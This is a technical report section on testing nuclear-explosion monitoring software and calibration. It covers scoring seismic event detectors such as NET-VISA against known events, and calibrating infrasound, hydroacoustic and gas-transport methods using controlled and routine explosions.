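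## Scoring automatic event detection against known events

Travel-time corrections only help once the software has detected an event's signals and grouped them correctly. Otherwise, an analyst has to find the event by hand. *GraphAlign* (Michalenko, Manickam and Heck, 2022) reports that analysts build 42 per cent of the events in the reviewed bulletin themselves and reject 38 per cent of those the automatic system proposes. Building a missed event takes an analyst 4 to 10 times as long as rejecting a false one.

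An agency can use known events to measure how often the software succeeds:

1. Choose known events that played no part in tuning the software.
2. Set a matching window, which is how close in time and place an automatic event must be to count as the same event.
3. Run the software on the recordings and count the hits (known events with a match) and the misses.
4. For the hits, compare the computed epicentre, depth and origin time with the known ones, and count how many error ellipses contain the true epicentre.

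### Two programs for building events

The IDC's established program for this step is Global Association (GA). It covers the Earth with a grid and, for each grid point, looks for combinations of detections that an event there could have produced. It then resolves overlaps between these candidates using many hand-tuned settings.

A newer program, NET-VISA, uses a probability model that estimates how often events occur in each place, how likely each station is to detect them, how far arrival times stray from the predictions, and how often stations report false detections. It then searches for the set of events that best explains all the detections. It proposes an event, attaches detections to it, adjusts its position, and drops it if the detections are easier to explain without it. It also treats a proposed event as less likely if a sensitive station nearby recorded nothing.

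Both programs start from the same detections, so comparing them tests how well they group signals and locate events, but not how well the earlier software picks signals out of the noise.

### The 2017 test

Bondár and colleagues tested NET-VISA in the same 2017 study that compared RSTT with older corrections. They looked for each of 292 GT5 events from 2013 in SEL3, the analysts' LEB and a list from an offline run of NET-VISA. An event matched if its origin time was within 2 minutes of the known time and its latitude and longitude were each within 5 degrees. They also checked by hand whether the events shared arrivals at IMS stations.

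They found 142 of the known events in at least one list. The other 150, mostly small local or regional events, were in none.

| List | Known events found | Share of the 142 | Share of all 292 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEL3 | 98 | 69% | 34% |
| LEB (analysts) | 125 | 88% | 43% |
| NET-VISA | 129 | 91% | 44% |

Bondár and colleagues report that NET-VISA built 22 per cent more of the known events than SEL3. This is a difference in percentage points, since NET-VISA built 129 of the 142 events (91 per cent) and SEL3 built 98 (69 per cent). The same gain of 31 events is a relative increase of 32 per cent. It reduces the misses by 70 per cent among the 142 events, from 44 to 13, but by 16 per cent among all 292, from 194 to 163.

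This gain is too large to be due to chance. NET-VISA missed 13 of the 142 events, so SEL3 contained at most 13 that NET-VISA missed, while NET-VISA found at least 31 that SEL3 lacked.

NET-VISA's lead of four events over the analysts is much weaker evidence. It built 16 or 17 events that the LEB lacked, and the LEB had 12 or 13 that NET-VISA lacked. If each of these events had been equally likely to appear only in NET-VISA's results or only in the LEB, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time. The analysts also worked from SEL3 without seeing NET-VISA's proposals, and if they had seen them, they might have accepted many of the 16 events that only NET-VISA built.

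### Choosing the denominator

The total of 142 depends on which lists are compared. Sixteen of these events count only because NET-VISA built them. If Bondár and colleagues had compared only SEL3 and the LEB, the total would have been 126, and the analysts would have scored 99 per cent instead of 88. Adding another program to the comparison could lower every score again.

The total of 292 doesn't have this problem, but it probably includes events too small for any program to build from IMS recordings. The 44 per cent rate therefore reflects the limits of the network as well as the software.

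An agency can avoid both problems by choosing the denominator before it runs the software. From each event's magnitude and location, it can predict which stations should have recorded a clear signal, and keep only the events with enough such stations. It can also have an analyst look for signals at the predicted times, to determine whether the software missed signals that the network recorded or the network recorded none.

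The overall detection rate also depends on the mix of magnitudes in the list. Suppose the software finds 76 of 80 larger events and 10 of 20 smaller ones, for an overall rate of 86 per cent. If the agency cares equally about both sizes, it can give each group half the weight, and the rate falls to 72.5 per cent. Bondár and colleagues reported only overall rates, so their results can't be reweighted this way. Weighting also can't make up for a shortage of small events, because 10 hits out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 30 to 70 per cent.

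### How close is close enough

The 2017 matching window was very loose. Five degrees of latitude is about 556 km, and near the equator an event in the corner of the window could be almost 790 km from the true epicentre. Lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so at 60 degrees north the window was only half as wide from east to west, whereas a limit in kilometres would be the same everywhere.

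A loose window makes accidental matches possible. In a later run for 2013, NET-VISA built about 62,000 events, or roughly 170 a day. At that rate, a window of 2 minutes either side of a known event would contain at least one unrelated event somewhere in the world about 38 per cent of the time. But at the equator, the 10-by-10-degree box covers only about 0.24 per cent of the Earth's surface. If events were spread evenly over the globe, about one known event in 900 would get an accidental match.

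If aftershocks cause the software to build an event in the same box every ten minutes on average, the chance of an accidental match rises to about one in three. The manual check for shared arrivals was therefore essential, because an unrelated event would normally be built from different signals.

A strict window has the opposite fault, because it counts a detected but badly located event as a miss. NET-VISA's median location error was 45 km, so a 45 km limit would keep only about 65 of its 129 hits and lower its score from 91 to about 46 per cent of the 142 events. The analysts' locations were much more accurate, so their score would then almost certainly be higher than NET-VISA's. An agency should report the hits for at least two windows, a loose one to show whether the software detected the event and a strict one to show whether the location is useful.

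Some matching rules combine several features. Michalenko and colleagues used the Event Commonality Score, which measures from 0 to 1 how well an automatic event agrees with one in a reference list. They chose to count an automatic event as real if it scored above 0.3, and a different threshold would change the results.

Hits can also include duplicates, where more than one automatic event matches the same known event. In the 2017 test, five NET-VISA events matched two known events, and two SEL3 events matched one known event. An analyst has to remove each duplicate, so an agency should count the known event once and report the extra copies separately.

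### The quality of the hits

The analysts' median mislocation was 10 km, less than a quarter of NET-VISA's. Inspectors who searched up to 18 km from NET-VISA's epicentres, roughly the farthest the treaty allows, would have missed the source more than half the time. NET-VISA made fewer extreme errors than SEL3, but its locations were more scattered and somewhat worse overall. It did not yet use SSSCs to group arrivals, and Bondár and colleagues found that a later version located events better.

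Part of the gap may arise because each program's median covers different events. The events that only NET-VISA found were probably small ones with few readings, which are hard to locate. Including them raises NET-VISA's median mislocation but doesn't affect the median of a program that missed them. A fair comparison of mislocation uses only the events that appear in every list.

Most of NET-VISA's error ellipses were smaller than 1,000 square km, but they often failed to contain the true epicentre. Bondár and colleagues describe the analysts' ellipses as somewhat inflated, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that those ellipses contained the true epicentre 80 per cent of the time, against a nominal 90. The 80 per cent figure is better evidence because it comes from a direct count.

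NET-VISA estimated depth and origin time better than SEL3. It didn't place shallow events too deep, an error that could make an explosion look like an earthquake. However, a program biased toward shallow depths will score well on a list of mostly shallow events, so the test would need more deep earthquakes to show whether NET-VISA can identify them.

### Automatic location of the Dead Sea shots

The three Dead Sea explosions of 1999 provided a smaller but more precise test. In *Detection and Location of the Dead Sea Shots Using Advanced Processing Techniques*, Pinsky, Shapira and colleagues ran an automatic location program on recordings from Israel and Jordan. The program first estimates a rough location from the overall shape of the signals and uses it to predict when the P and S waves should arrive. It then searches near those times for the exact onsets, discards readings that fit badly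 and computes the final location.

The errors below are calculated from the coordinates that Pinsky and colleagues published. On their scale, all three shots had a true depth of 0.5 km.

| Charge | Analyst's epicentre error | Automatic epicentre error | Analyst's depth | Automatic depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kg | 3.9 km | 0.8 km | 2 km | 0 km |
| 2,060 kg | 1.5 km | 0.6 km | 3 km | 1 km |
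| 5,000 kg | 1.3 km | under 0.1 km | 2 km | 5 km |

The comparison between the program and the analyst was unfair because they used different models of the local rock. The analyst used the conventional model, while the program used a new one that Pinsky and colleagues had fitted to arrival times from the same three shots. The new model reduced the typical residual from 0.71 to 0.20 seconds, so much of the program's large apparent advantage may come from the model. To test the software alone, the analyst and the program should use the same model, preferably on an explosion that nobody used to build it. Each quantity also needs its own score. For the largest shot, the program placed the epicentre almost perfectly but the depth 4.5 km too low.

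The shots also tested detection. Within 500 km, even the simplest detector found all three. At GERESS, an IMS array in Germany about 2,400 km away, the routine software missed even the largest. Pinsky and colleagues knew when the wave should arrive and recovered the signal by keeping only frequencies around 1 Hz. One standard method then gave a direction 4 degrees from the true one, an error of about 170 km at that distance. At many other stations beyond 800 km, they could not extract a signal at all. Better software might fix the miss at GERESS, but detection at those other stations would require a larger explosion or quieter recordings.

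### Why false events need a different test

A list of known events contains only real ones, so it can't show how many false events a program creates. For example, a program that declared an event everywhere every minute would find all 292 events in the 2017 test.

Comparing the lengths of the event lists provides a rough check. GA built about 54,000 events for 2013, and NET-VISA's later list had about 62,000, or 15 per cent more. NET-VISA had found 32 per cent more of the known events, so it did more than declare extra events at random.

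Agencies usually count false events by comparing the automatic list with the analysts' bulletin. Sandia National Laboratories showed the weakness of this method when it tested its own program, PEDAL, against GA. In *Global and Local Scale High-Resolution Seismic Event Catalogs for Algorithm Development*, Young, Linville and colleagues scored the same output from both programs against three reference lists.

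Scored against the LEB, PEDAL missed about 100 fewer events than GA and reported about 30 fewer false ones. The team examined PEDAL's "false" events and found that many were real. They suspected that the IDC's analysts had run out of time, so an expert analyst reviewed the data again with no deadline. PEDAL scored better against the new list, but many of its remaining "false" events were also real.

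Finally, the analyst dropped the requirement for three stations and included every convincing event that could be located. The resulting Unconstrained Global Event Bulletin (UGEB) covers two weeks in May 2010 and grew from 1,494 events to 11,378. When the unchanged outputs of both programs were scored against this list, PEDAL had about 250 fewer misses and about 350 fewer false events than GA.

The UGEB is much better than the LEB for counting false events, but it doesn't replace ground truth. The analyst worked from the same IMS recordings as the software, so the locations aren't independent, and some events are based on data from a single station. The UGEB also covers only two weeks, probably because building such a list is slow.

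It takes less work to have analysts review only the disputed events. In an early trial, two analysts examined 116 NET-VISA events from three days that were missing from the LEB. They accepted 42 as real, six of which met the criteria for the REB, and could not confirm the other 74.

Acceptance rules also affect the count. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023) found that NET-VISA outperformed GA but built some events that did not meet the IDC's criteria. Applying the criteria reduced its performance by 5 per cent. The choice between the LEB and the REB as the reference list matters more than it used to, because the share of LEB events that do not reach the REB rose from 4 per cent in 2002 to 26 per cent in 2022.

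To rank programs, an agency must decide how many false events it will tolerate to avoid one miss. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called mismatch, which gives a missed event roughly ten times the weight of a false one. Suppose program A misses 20 events and creates 300 false ones, while program B misses 40 and creates 150. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false event, A ranks higher because its weighted total is lower, at 500 against 550. If a miss counts four times as much, B ranks higher, at 310 against 380. Both weights fall within the range of analyst time that Michalenko and colleagues give, but neither reflects the harm of missing a nuclear test.

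### Events unlike those on the list

Known events are mostly earthquakes in active regions, while the monitoring system has to find an explosion anywhere. This is a particular concern for NET-VISA, which assigns a higher probability to events in places with many past earthquakes.

NET-VISA's designers gave every place on Earth some probability of an event, to allow for explosions in unusual locations. NET-VISA gave North Korea's February 2013 nuclear test a total score of 821.5 on a logarithmic scale, of which the location contributed −12.7. Location scores for the events it built that year ranged from −4.4 to −23.8. The test's unusual location therefore made almost no difference. But a much smaller explosion, with only a few weak detections, would have a far lower total, so the same penalty could matter.

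SIGVISA, a proposed successor to NET-VISA, works directly with the recorded ground motion instead of a list of detections. It can recognise a repeat of an earlier event from the detailed shape of the signal, and it uses a simpler description where there are no earlier events. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Moore and Russell, 2017) tested it on data from the western United States, where it found three times as many events as earlier methods and reduced the average location error by a factor of four. Initial results suggested that it also did at least as well as existing systems where no earlier events had occurred nearby, which is closer to the problem of detecting a test at a new site.

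### Adding known signals to real recordings

Where suitable explosions don't exist, researchers can add the signal of a known explosion to other recordings. They then know what the software should find, and can repeat the trial thousands of times at different signal strengths.

Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz (2025), in *Signals of Explosions in Earthquakes*, used this method to test whether an earthquake could hide an explosion. They took explosion signals recorded by NVAR, an array in Nevada, scaled them down to imitate smaller charges, and added them to real data, some quiet and some containing earthquakes. Then they ran a correlation detector, which slides a stored signal along the recording and looks for a close match.

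In ordinary background noise, the detector found a shallowly buried 1.7-ton explosion 97 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 37 per cent when the signal overlapped with waves from an earthquake within about 100 seconds and 250 km of the explosion, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025). Signals from earthquake swarms and other repeating events also masked one another, reducing their detection rate from 92 to 16 per cent.

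The result contradicts the National Research Council's 2012 conclusion that earthquakes can't effectively hide explosions. It is strong evidence for this detector and array, and the true detection rates could be even lower because the added signals were scaled copies of explosion signals like those the detector was looking for. This makes them easier to recognise than the signals of a new explosion. A small explosion also produces a different mix of frequencies from a large one, which scaling the amplitude doesn't reproduce. However, a state would have to time its test to coincide with a nearby earthquake, and other stations or radioactive gases might reveal the test.

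Carmichael and his colleagues scaled real signals because too little is known about the high-frequency waves from small explosions to simulate them accurately. Simulation works better for testing how software groups arrivals, because the researcher can decide in advance which arrivals belong to which event. *Benchmarking seismic phase associators* (2025) compares programs on synthetic scenarios.

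Synthetic events reflect the assumptions of whoever makes them. Kushida and Le Bras have worked on generating events from the probabilities in NET-VISA. These events could be useful for testing other programs, but NET-VISA would have an unfair advantage on them because they would match its model of the Earth exactly.

*A Virtual Experiment to Quantify Gains in Explosion Monitoring Techniques* (Carmichael, Berg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US national laboratories tested a complete processing system between October 2022 and February 2024. They combined real and simulated events in and around the Nevada test site. The data included seismic, sound and electromagnetic recordings and synthetic radioactive signatures. The laboratories first measured a baseline system's performance, then added new methods and measured the gains and losses. Running the baseline on the same data is good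 practice because it separates the effect of a new method from the difficulty of the events.

An agency could go further by making the insertion blind. A small group would add signals to a copy of the live data without telling the analysts or the software team when or where. This would test the whole process, including whether analysts notice an event that the software has missed. The group would have to keep the altered data out of the official bulletins and reveal every insertion afterwards. No such trial at the IDC appears to be public.

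### Recent tests of machine learning

Many newer detectors are neural networks, programs that learn from examples to recognize arriving waves. PhaseNet is one of the most widely used. Heck, Garcia and Tibi (2023), in *International Monitoring System 3-component seismic signal detection*, trained it on 14 years of IMS signals from the LEB, excluding the test period, and tested it on the UGEB.

Precision is the share of declared detections that are real, and recall is the share of real signals that the network finds. With more stretches of pure noise in the training data, precision rose from 0.15 to 0.40 and recall fell from 0.60 to 0.50. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), combines the two. The best version trained on IMS data had an F1 score of 0.49, compared with 0.24 for the best of eight versions trained on other data.

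The IMS versions found about as many real signals as the others but produced only about a tenth as many false detections. A test that used only known events would not have shown this advantage. The training labels were still imperfect, because Heck and colleagues treated stretches without an LEB signal as noise, and the UGEB shows that the LEB omits many real events. They reduced the problem by excluding stretches with strong unexplained signals.

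Michalenko and colleagues faced the same problem when they trained a network to filter out GA's false events. They labelled an automatic event as false if it had no good match in the LEB. Some of these events were probably real, so the filter may have learned to discard the kind of small event that analysts overlook, and it could still score well against the LEB.

More recent work has concentrated on arrays. In *Deep learning models for regional phase detection on seismic stations*, Myklebust and Köhler (2024) modified PhaseNet to handle the longer signals of regional events. Using only one station of the ARCES array in northern Norway, the modified model outperformed the array's existing detector over four days of continuous data. In *Assessing deep learning for seismic array processing pipelines*, Kohler, Dando and colleagues (2025) also found clear improvements for regional events in northern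 Europe.

A later study by the same Norwegian group used 30 years of recordings to test three ways of combining the signals from an array's sensors. According to a July 2026 summary in Eos, a science news magazine, the most accurate was to combine the signals by a classic method before passing them to the network. Having the network combine the signals was faster but somewhat less accurate. The network performed poorly outside the regions in its training data, mainly on S waves. An agency should therefore test such a detector separately for each region and wave type, because a good result for P waves in Norway is weak evidence of how well the detector will work on S waves in central Asia.

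Steinberg and Gaebler (2025), in *Deep learning based phase picking on seismological IMS stations*, trained PhaseNet and a similar network on readings from REB events between 2013 and 2023. They evaluated both on REB readings not used in training. This measures how closely the networks match IDC analysts' readings, including any habits or errors the analysts share. Known explosions would be an independent check, because their true arrival times don't depend on an analyst's judgement, although the recordings still have to be clear enough to read.

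### NET-VISA at the IDC

In 2018 Bondár and colleagues wrote that the IDC was in the final phase of adopting NET-VISA for its next generation of software. Analysts had begun using it routinely that January, reviewing SEL3 first and then the additional events NET-VISA proposed. Shashkin and colleagues reported that by September 2025 the IDC was adding NET-VISA events to its standard automatic lists.

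NET-VISA originally updated its probabilities every week from recent analyst-reviewed events. Experts worried that an error in an update could disrupt operations, so Shashkin and colleagues tested fixed probabilities based on about ten years of data. Over eight weeks, the fixed probabilities raised the share of LEB events that NET-VISA found from 77.0 to 78.0 per cent and lowered the mismatch from 0.233 to 0.228. The improvement is small, but it suggests that the IDC can use fixed probabilities without losing accuracy.

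NET-VISA's success has also made the LEB a less independent test of it. Since 2018, analysts have seen its proposals before completing the bulletin, so an event may be in the LEB because NET-VISA suggested it. Comparisons with SEL3 have a similar problem now that the automatic lists include NET-VISA events. To repeat the 2017 test on recent data, the IDC would need to run GA and NET-VISA separately and score both against events that neither program nor the IDC's analysts helped identify.

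## Calibrating for sound in air and water and for drifting gases

A seismic travel-time correction can stay valid for decades because the rock along the path hardly changes. The rest of the IMS depends on sound in the air, sound in the oceans and gases carried by the wind, all of which travel through air or water that moves and changes temperature. According to *Characterization of the Infrasonic Wavefield from Repeating Seismo-Acoustic Events* (Gibbons, Kværna and Näsholm, 2019), one calibration explosion is essentially enough for a given seismic network. Calibrating for sound in the air takes many explosions because the atmosphere changes by the hour, season and year.

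### How the wind decides which stations record a blast

Infrasound is sound too low in pitch for people to hear, and it can travel thousands of kilometres. IMS stations record it with arrays of sensitive pressure sensors, which give the direction of the source as seismic arrays do.

Much of the sound from an explosion at the surface travels upward. It bends back toward the ground if it reaches a layer where the effective sound speed is at least as high as at the surface. The effective sound speed is the speed of sound in still air plus the speed of the wind along the path. Sound moves faster in warm air than in cold.

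Suppose the speed of sound is 340 m/s at the ground and 330 m/s in still air 50 km up. A tailwind of 30 m/s raises the effective speed there to 360 m/s, so the sound bends back to the ground. A headwind of 30 m/s lowers it to 300 m/s, and the sound keeps rising. It may come back from the thermosphere, above about 90 km, where the air is very hot, but the thin air there absorbs much of it.

The most important wind is the stratospheric jet, between about 40 and 60 km up. In *Large-Scale Controlled Surface Explosions at Sayarim, Israel, at Different Weather Patterns*, Gitterman, Given and colleagues describe its yearly pattern over Israel's Negev desert. In spring and summer it blows steadily from east to west, so stations to the west are more likely to record a blast. In autumn and winter it usually blows from west to east, but sudden stratospheric warmings can disrupt it for weeks.

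Travel times also vary. Sound that returns from the stratosphere usually travels at 260 to 310 m/s, measured along the ground, so it could reach a station 3,000 km away at any time within a window of about half an hour.

### The Sayarim explosions

The Geophysical Institute of Israel, which had fired the Dead Sea and Rotem shots, set off three large charges at the Sayarim Military Range in the Negev to calibrate infrasound stations. The US Army Space and Missile Defense Command sponsored the first, in August 2009. The institute and the CTBT's organisation in Vienna jointly planned the other two, which were fired in January 2011 to repeat the test under winter winds.

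| Date | Mass of explosive | TNT equivalent | Where stations detected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2009 | 81.7 t | 96 t | west and northwest, out to about 3,500 km, including IMS stations in Germany and Tunisia |
| 24 January 2011 | 10.2 t | 7.4–7.5 t | east |
| 26 January 2011 | 102.1 t | 77–78 t | east and northeast, out to 6,250 km, including IMS stations in Kazakhstan, Russia and Mongolia |

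The large 2011 charge was 25 per cent heavier than the large 2009 charge, but its TNT equivalent was about a fifth smaller. The 2009 charge consisted mostly of cast explosives more powerful than TNT, whereas the team used a weaker mixture of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil in 2011. *Overview of the 2009 and 2011 Sayarim Infrasound Calibration Experiments* (Fee, Waxler and colleagues, 2013) gives the lower figures for 2011, and Gitterman and colleagues give the higher ones. *Infrasound Calibration in the Eastern Mediterranean* (Coyne, Given and colleagues, 2011) rounds them to 8 and 80 tonnes.

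The team calculated the TNT equivalents from pressure gauges 100 to 600 m from the charges. *Sayarim Infrasound Calibration Explosion* (Gitterman, 2010) puts the 2009 blast at 152 tonnes based on peak pressure, 54 tonnes based on the duration of the pressure pulse, and 96 tonnes based on the impulse, which is the pressure added up over the whole pulse. Gitterman prefers the impulse because a peak is just one point on the record. The readings support this choice, since the five usable gauges agreed more closely by impulse (92 to 101 tonnes) than by peak pressure (123 to 164 tonnes).

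The team stacked the explosives in a compact pyramid and detonated it from the bottom up to send as much energy as possible into the air. The 2009 crater was smaller than predicted from earlier explosions, and the seismic magnitude was 2.5 instead of the expected 2.7 or 2.8. For the 2011 shots, a wire loop on the detonator, connected to a satellite-timed clock, recorded the firing time. Many observers 9 km from the last shot heard two booms and thought there had been two explosions, but the gauges showed that the second boom was a later shock wave from the same blast.

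For the 2011 shots, field teams set up about 20 temporary arrays in 13 countries, from France to Oman. They tried to cover every direction because winter winds are unreliable. On 16 January, the stratospheric winds over Sayarim blew west at about 40 km up, north at 60 km and east at 70 km. By 24 January they blew mainly east. Gitterman and colleagues think stations across Europe and the Middle East would probably have detected the sound if the team had fired a week earlier. A prediction based only on the season would have been the same for both weeks.

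No station at regional distances to the west detected either January shot. To the east, every array detected the large shot except those in Iraq, which had logistical problems, and the one in Djibouti, which lies mostly to the south. The evidence from 2009 is weaker on this point because no IMS station to the east detected that shot and the team had placed no temporary arrays there.

Sound from the large January shot reached stations nearly twice as far away as sound from the 2009 shot, even though the January shot had a smaller TNT equivalent. Fee and colleagues report stratospheric winds of up to 80 m/s in January 2011, and their models correctly predicted that the sound would lose less strength downwind than in 2009. The models also predicted the main 2009 arrivals well but missed a second group of slower, higher-pitched arrivals, which Fee and colleagues attribute to atmospheric features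 too fine for the weather data to show.

Winds near the ground also affected the pressure. On 26 January, a low-level wind made the pressure south of the charge up to four times as high as at similar distances to the east. There was no such wind two days earlier, and the measurements then agreed better with the predictions.

Published accounts of the shots contain a few errors. UNifeed's *Israel / Nuclear Tests* (2011) puts the last shot in February and the Mongolian station 6,500 km away. Gitterman and colleagues give a more reliable date and distance, because they list the firing time to a hundredth of a second.

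### What the first shot showed about the IDC's estimates

The IDC used the recordings from Germany and Tunisia to estimate the size of the 2009 explosion. It tried several published formulas and got 300 to 500 tonnes, three to five times the true figure. One of the formulas is

*P* = 5945.7 *S*^(−1.4072), with *S* = *R* / √(2*W*),

where *W* is the yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT, *R* is the distance in kilometres and *P* is the pressure amplitude in pascals after a correction for wind. To make this correction, analysts multiply the measured amplitude by 10^(−0.019*v*), where *v* is the tailwind in metres per second at a height of 50 km.

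The estimate is very sensitive to this wind. Because *W* grows as the 1.42 power of *P*, using a tailwind 10 m/s too low makes the yield 1.9 times too high. Using one 20 m/s too low makes it 3.5 times too high, enough to produce a result like the IDC's.

Wind is a plausible cause of the error. Gitterman reports that with a different measure of the wind, the amplitudes at distant stations agreed closely with the same formula. A newer formula gave about 100 tonnes from the Tunisian recording. But one explosion can't show which method works best in other weather, and Gitterman called for more shots in different seasons.

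According to *The International Data Centre infrasound processing system, a 25 years travel*, the IDC's infrasound processing became operational in 2010, and its analysts reviewed more than 40,000 infrasound events over the next twelve years.

### Explosions that cost the agency nothing

Shots like those at Sayarim are too expensive to repeat often, but armies and mines set off large explosions at the same places year after year. At the Sayarim range, the army routinely destroys old ammunition in charges of up to 40 tonnes. *Seismoacoustic observation of surface explosions in Israel region* (Ben Horin, 2021) proposes using these explosions, with the three calibration shots as a reference for their positions and yields.

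Someone still has to check what happened on the ground. On 20 May 2019 the range set off three charges of about 10, 20 and 22 tonnes within roughly two minutes. The IDC's reviewed bulletin listed only one event, and anyone who took it for a single explosion would have calibrated the network with the wrong yield.

The best-studied series of this kind is at Hukkakero in northern Finland, where the military destroys old ammunition every August and September in surface explosions of about 20 tonnes, often one a day. NORSAR's *Stratospheric and Thermospheric Infrasound Signals Recorded at IS37* (2015) reports that the 2014 blasts all took place within about 150 m of the same point.

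The military doesn't need to report the time of each blast, because analysts can work it out from the seismic waves recorded at ARCES, an array in northern Norway 178 km away. The rock doesn't change, so these waves look almost identical every time, and a correlation detector picks them out with practically no false alarms. The P wave takes 29 seconds to arrive, and analysts subtract this to get the origin time to within about a second. The sound arrives about ten minutes later and travels only about 300 m in a second, so the timing is more than accurate enough.

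### What 598 explosions reveal

Blixt, Näsholm and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating tropospheric and stratospheric winds using infrasound from explosions*, examined 598 Hukkakero blasts from 1988 to 2017. Sound reached ARCES after 99 per cent of the explosions, although the station should have been in a shadow zone, too far away for sound travelling near the ground and too close for sound returning from the stratosphere. When they traced sound rays through the weather data for each blast, only one blast had rays that came down within 200 km.

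Unusual weather could have explained the mismatch for three blasts but not for 598, so the fault has to lie in the model. Blixt and colleagues suggest that layers in the stratosphere too thin to appear in the weather data reflect part of the sound back down. When they added a reflection halfway along the path, the predicted travel times typically matched the observed ones to within 0.1 seconds. This match is weak evidence, because they traced many rays for each blast and kept the one whose time fitted best.

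The direction of the sound provides a better test. A crosswind carries the sound sideways, so it seems to come from a point to one side of the source. The error in direction, Δθ, follows from

tan Δθ = −*W* / *v*,

where *W* is the average crosswind along the path and *v* is the distance divided by the travel time. The average *v* was 279 m/s, so each metre per second of crosswind should shift the direction by about 0.21 degrees. The observed shift was 0.20 degrees.

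Blixt and colleagues first used only the crosswind at the height where they assumed the sound turned back, and its correlation with the direction errors was −0.35. When they averaged the crosswind along the whole path, the correlation strengthened to −0.90. They could not have reliably distinguished between these two explanations with three shots.

The correction matters more at long range. An average crosswind of 10 m/s shifts the apparent source by about 6 km at ARCES, but by more than 100 km at a station 3,000 km away.

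A long series of explosions also shows how often each kind of signal arrives. NORSAR's *Infrasound signals generated by atmospheric explosions in Finland* (2009) describes 36 blasts from 2008, the first year ARCES had pressure sensors. The sensors recorded sound after every blast, but clear thermospheric arrivals after only 11. An agency that fired only one shot would have had about a 70 per cent chance of recording no clear thermospheric signal, and might have concluded that none reaches the station.

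In 2014 the IMS station IS37 recorded 15 blasts at Hukkakero, 320 km away. For the 12 large ones, a standard model of the atmosphere predicted only thermospheric arrivals, although the station also recorded stratospheric ones. Adding small random disturbances to the model's winds reproduced the stratospheric arrivals. The researchers chose the strength of the disturbances to fit these same 12 blasts, so the improved model still needs testing on others. If it passes, they could use it to make tables of likely travel speeds for locating unknown events.

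Known blasts can also test location estimates. Gibbons and colleagues describe 40 Hukkakero explosions that the French atomic energy commission located from infrasound alone. Almost all the estimates were within 25 km of the true site, which is promising but slightly worse than the 18 km that the treaty's inspection area allows. The estimated origin times were nearly always too late. This consistent error is worth correcting, and its size can be measured from the known origin times. The locations relied mostly on four Swedish arrays, so the sparser IMS network would probably do worse.

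### The limits of a free series

The Finnish blasts all take place between 10 August and 20 September, when the stratospheric wind is reversing and is usually below 10 m/s. In January the wind averages more than 40 m/s at that latitude and can exceed 100 m/s. Thirty years of these blasts therefore provide little calibration for winter conditions.

Other series fill part of this gap. The Aitik mine in Sweden blasts once or twice a week all year. At a quarry in South Korea, researchers followed more than 1,000 explosions over two years. Gibbons and colleagues report that stratospheric sound travelled at an almost constant speed on the path east over the sea, but at a speed that varied with the seasons on the path west over land. Ignoring this variation biased the computed locations. In Kazakhstan, an array 250 km from a quarry recorded sound from only about 10 per cent of the blasts, all in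 winter.

Blasts on consecutive days also provide less evidence than the same number of independent blasts. Gibbons and colleagues found that travel times from Hukkakero change quite smoothly from one day to the next, so 15 blasts in two weeks sample far fewer than 15 independent states of the atmosphere. Aftershocks pose a similar problem because they share a path through the rock.

*Assimilation of atmospheric infrasound data to constrain tropospheric and stratospheric winds* (2020) describes experiments that used the Finnish recordings of the blasts to correct the winds in an atmospheric model. This may make the modeled winds more accurate, but an agency would then need other blasts to test predictions based on them.

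### A depth charge in the South Atlantic

Sound travels extremely well in the ocean because it stays trapped in a deep layer where it moves slowest and loses little energy. The IMS therefore needs only eleven hydroacoustic stations to cover the world's oceans. Six of them use underwater microphones called hydrophones.

On 15 November 2017 the Argentine submarine ARA San Juan disappeared with its crew. The IDC's automatic processing, which is designed to detect nuclear explosions, did not build an event. Analysts searched the recordings by hand and found a short signal at stations off Ascension Island in the Atlantic and the Crozet Islands in the Indian Ocean. CTBTO (2017) announced a position for the signal's source near the submarine's last known location.

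The Argentine navy then tested whether the stations could detect and locate a small source there. On 1 December an aircraft dropped a depth charge equivalent to about 100 kg of TNT, some 55 km from the announced position. Both stations recorded it clearly. The more distant one was nearly 8,000 km away, farther than the Mongolian station was from the 77-tonne blast it recorded at Sayarim.

The signals from the charge reached the hydrophones in the same order, and with nearly the same delays, as the signals from 15 November. This supports the announced location, because the two sources were close together and the sound followed similar paths. The drop time was only an estimate, which makes the charge less useful for measuring absolute travel times. But the charge could still calibrate the difference between the arrival times at two stations, which doesn't depend on the drop time.

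Vergoz (2019) describes a method that locates the submarine and the depth charge together, on the same principle as using Long Shot to correct Milrow. Searchers found the wreck a year and a day after the sinking, which gave an independent check. Acoustics Today's *Utilizing CTBT Hydroacoustic Stations* (2019) reports that the acoustic signals had located the submarine to within a thousandth of the distance the sound travelled, or roughly 6 to 8 km.

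One charge calibrates only the paths its sound can follow. *ARA San Juan loss* (2019) notes that the island of South Georgia blocks the direct path to the station at Diego Garcia. An agency can plan around an island because, unlike a headwind, it is there in every season. Conditions in the water do change, though more slowly than in the air. If the average sound speed changes by 0.1 per cent, a signal travelling 6,000 km arrives about 4 seconds earlier or later, which gives a distance error of about 6 km. The navy dropped its charge only 16 days after the submarine was lost, so conditions had probably changed little.

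### Known releases of gas

Radioactive gases can show that an explosion was nuclear, but they may drift for days before they reach a station. Analysts trace them back to possible sources with transport models, which use weather data to calculate where the air has been. The tracers in the Nevada experiments test how gas escapes through rock, but testing a transport model requires a known release into the open air.

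The European Tracer Experiment released a harmless gas from Brittany twice in 1994. On 23 October, scientists released 340 kg over about 12 hours, and 168 stations in 17 countries sampled the air. They made the second release three weeks later. The models reproduced the first cloud much better than the second, so a model that scores well on one release may not score well in different weather.

Factories that make medical isotopes are the free alternative, because they routinely release xenon-133, which nuclear explosions also produce. In a 2016 exercise, modellers tried to reproduce a month of measurements at six IMS stations, between 680 and about 17,000 km from a plant in Sydney, without knowing how much gas the plant had released. No combination of model and weather data was best at every station, and the scores did not depend on distance from the plant.

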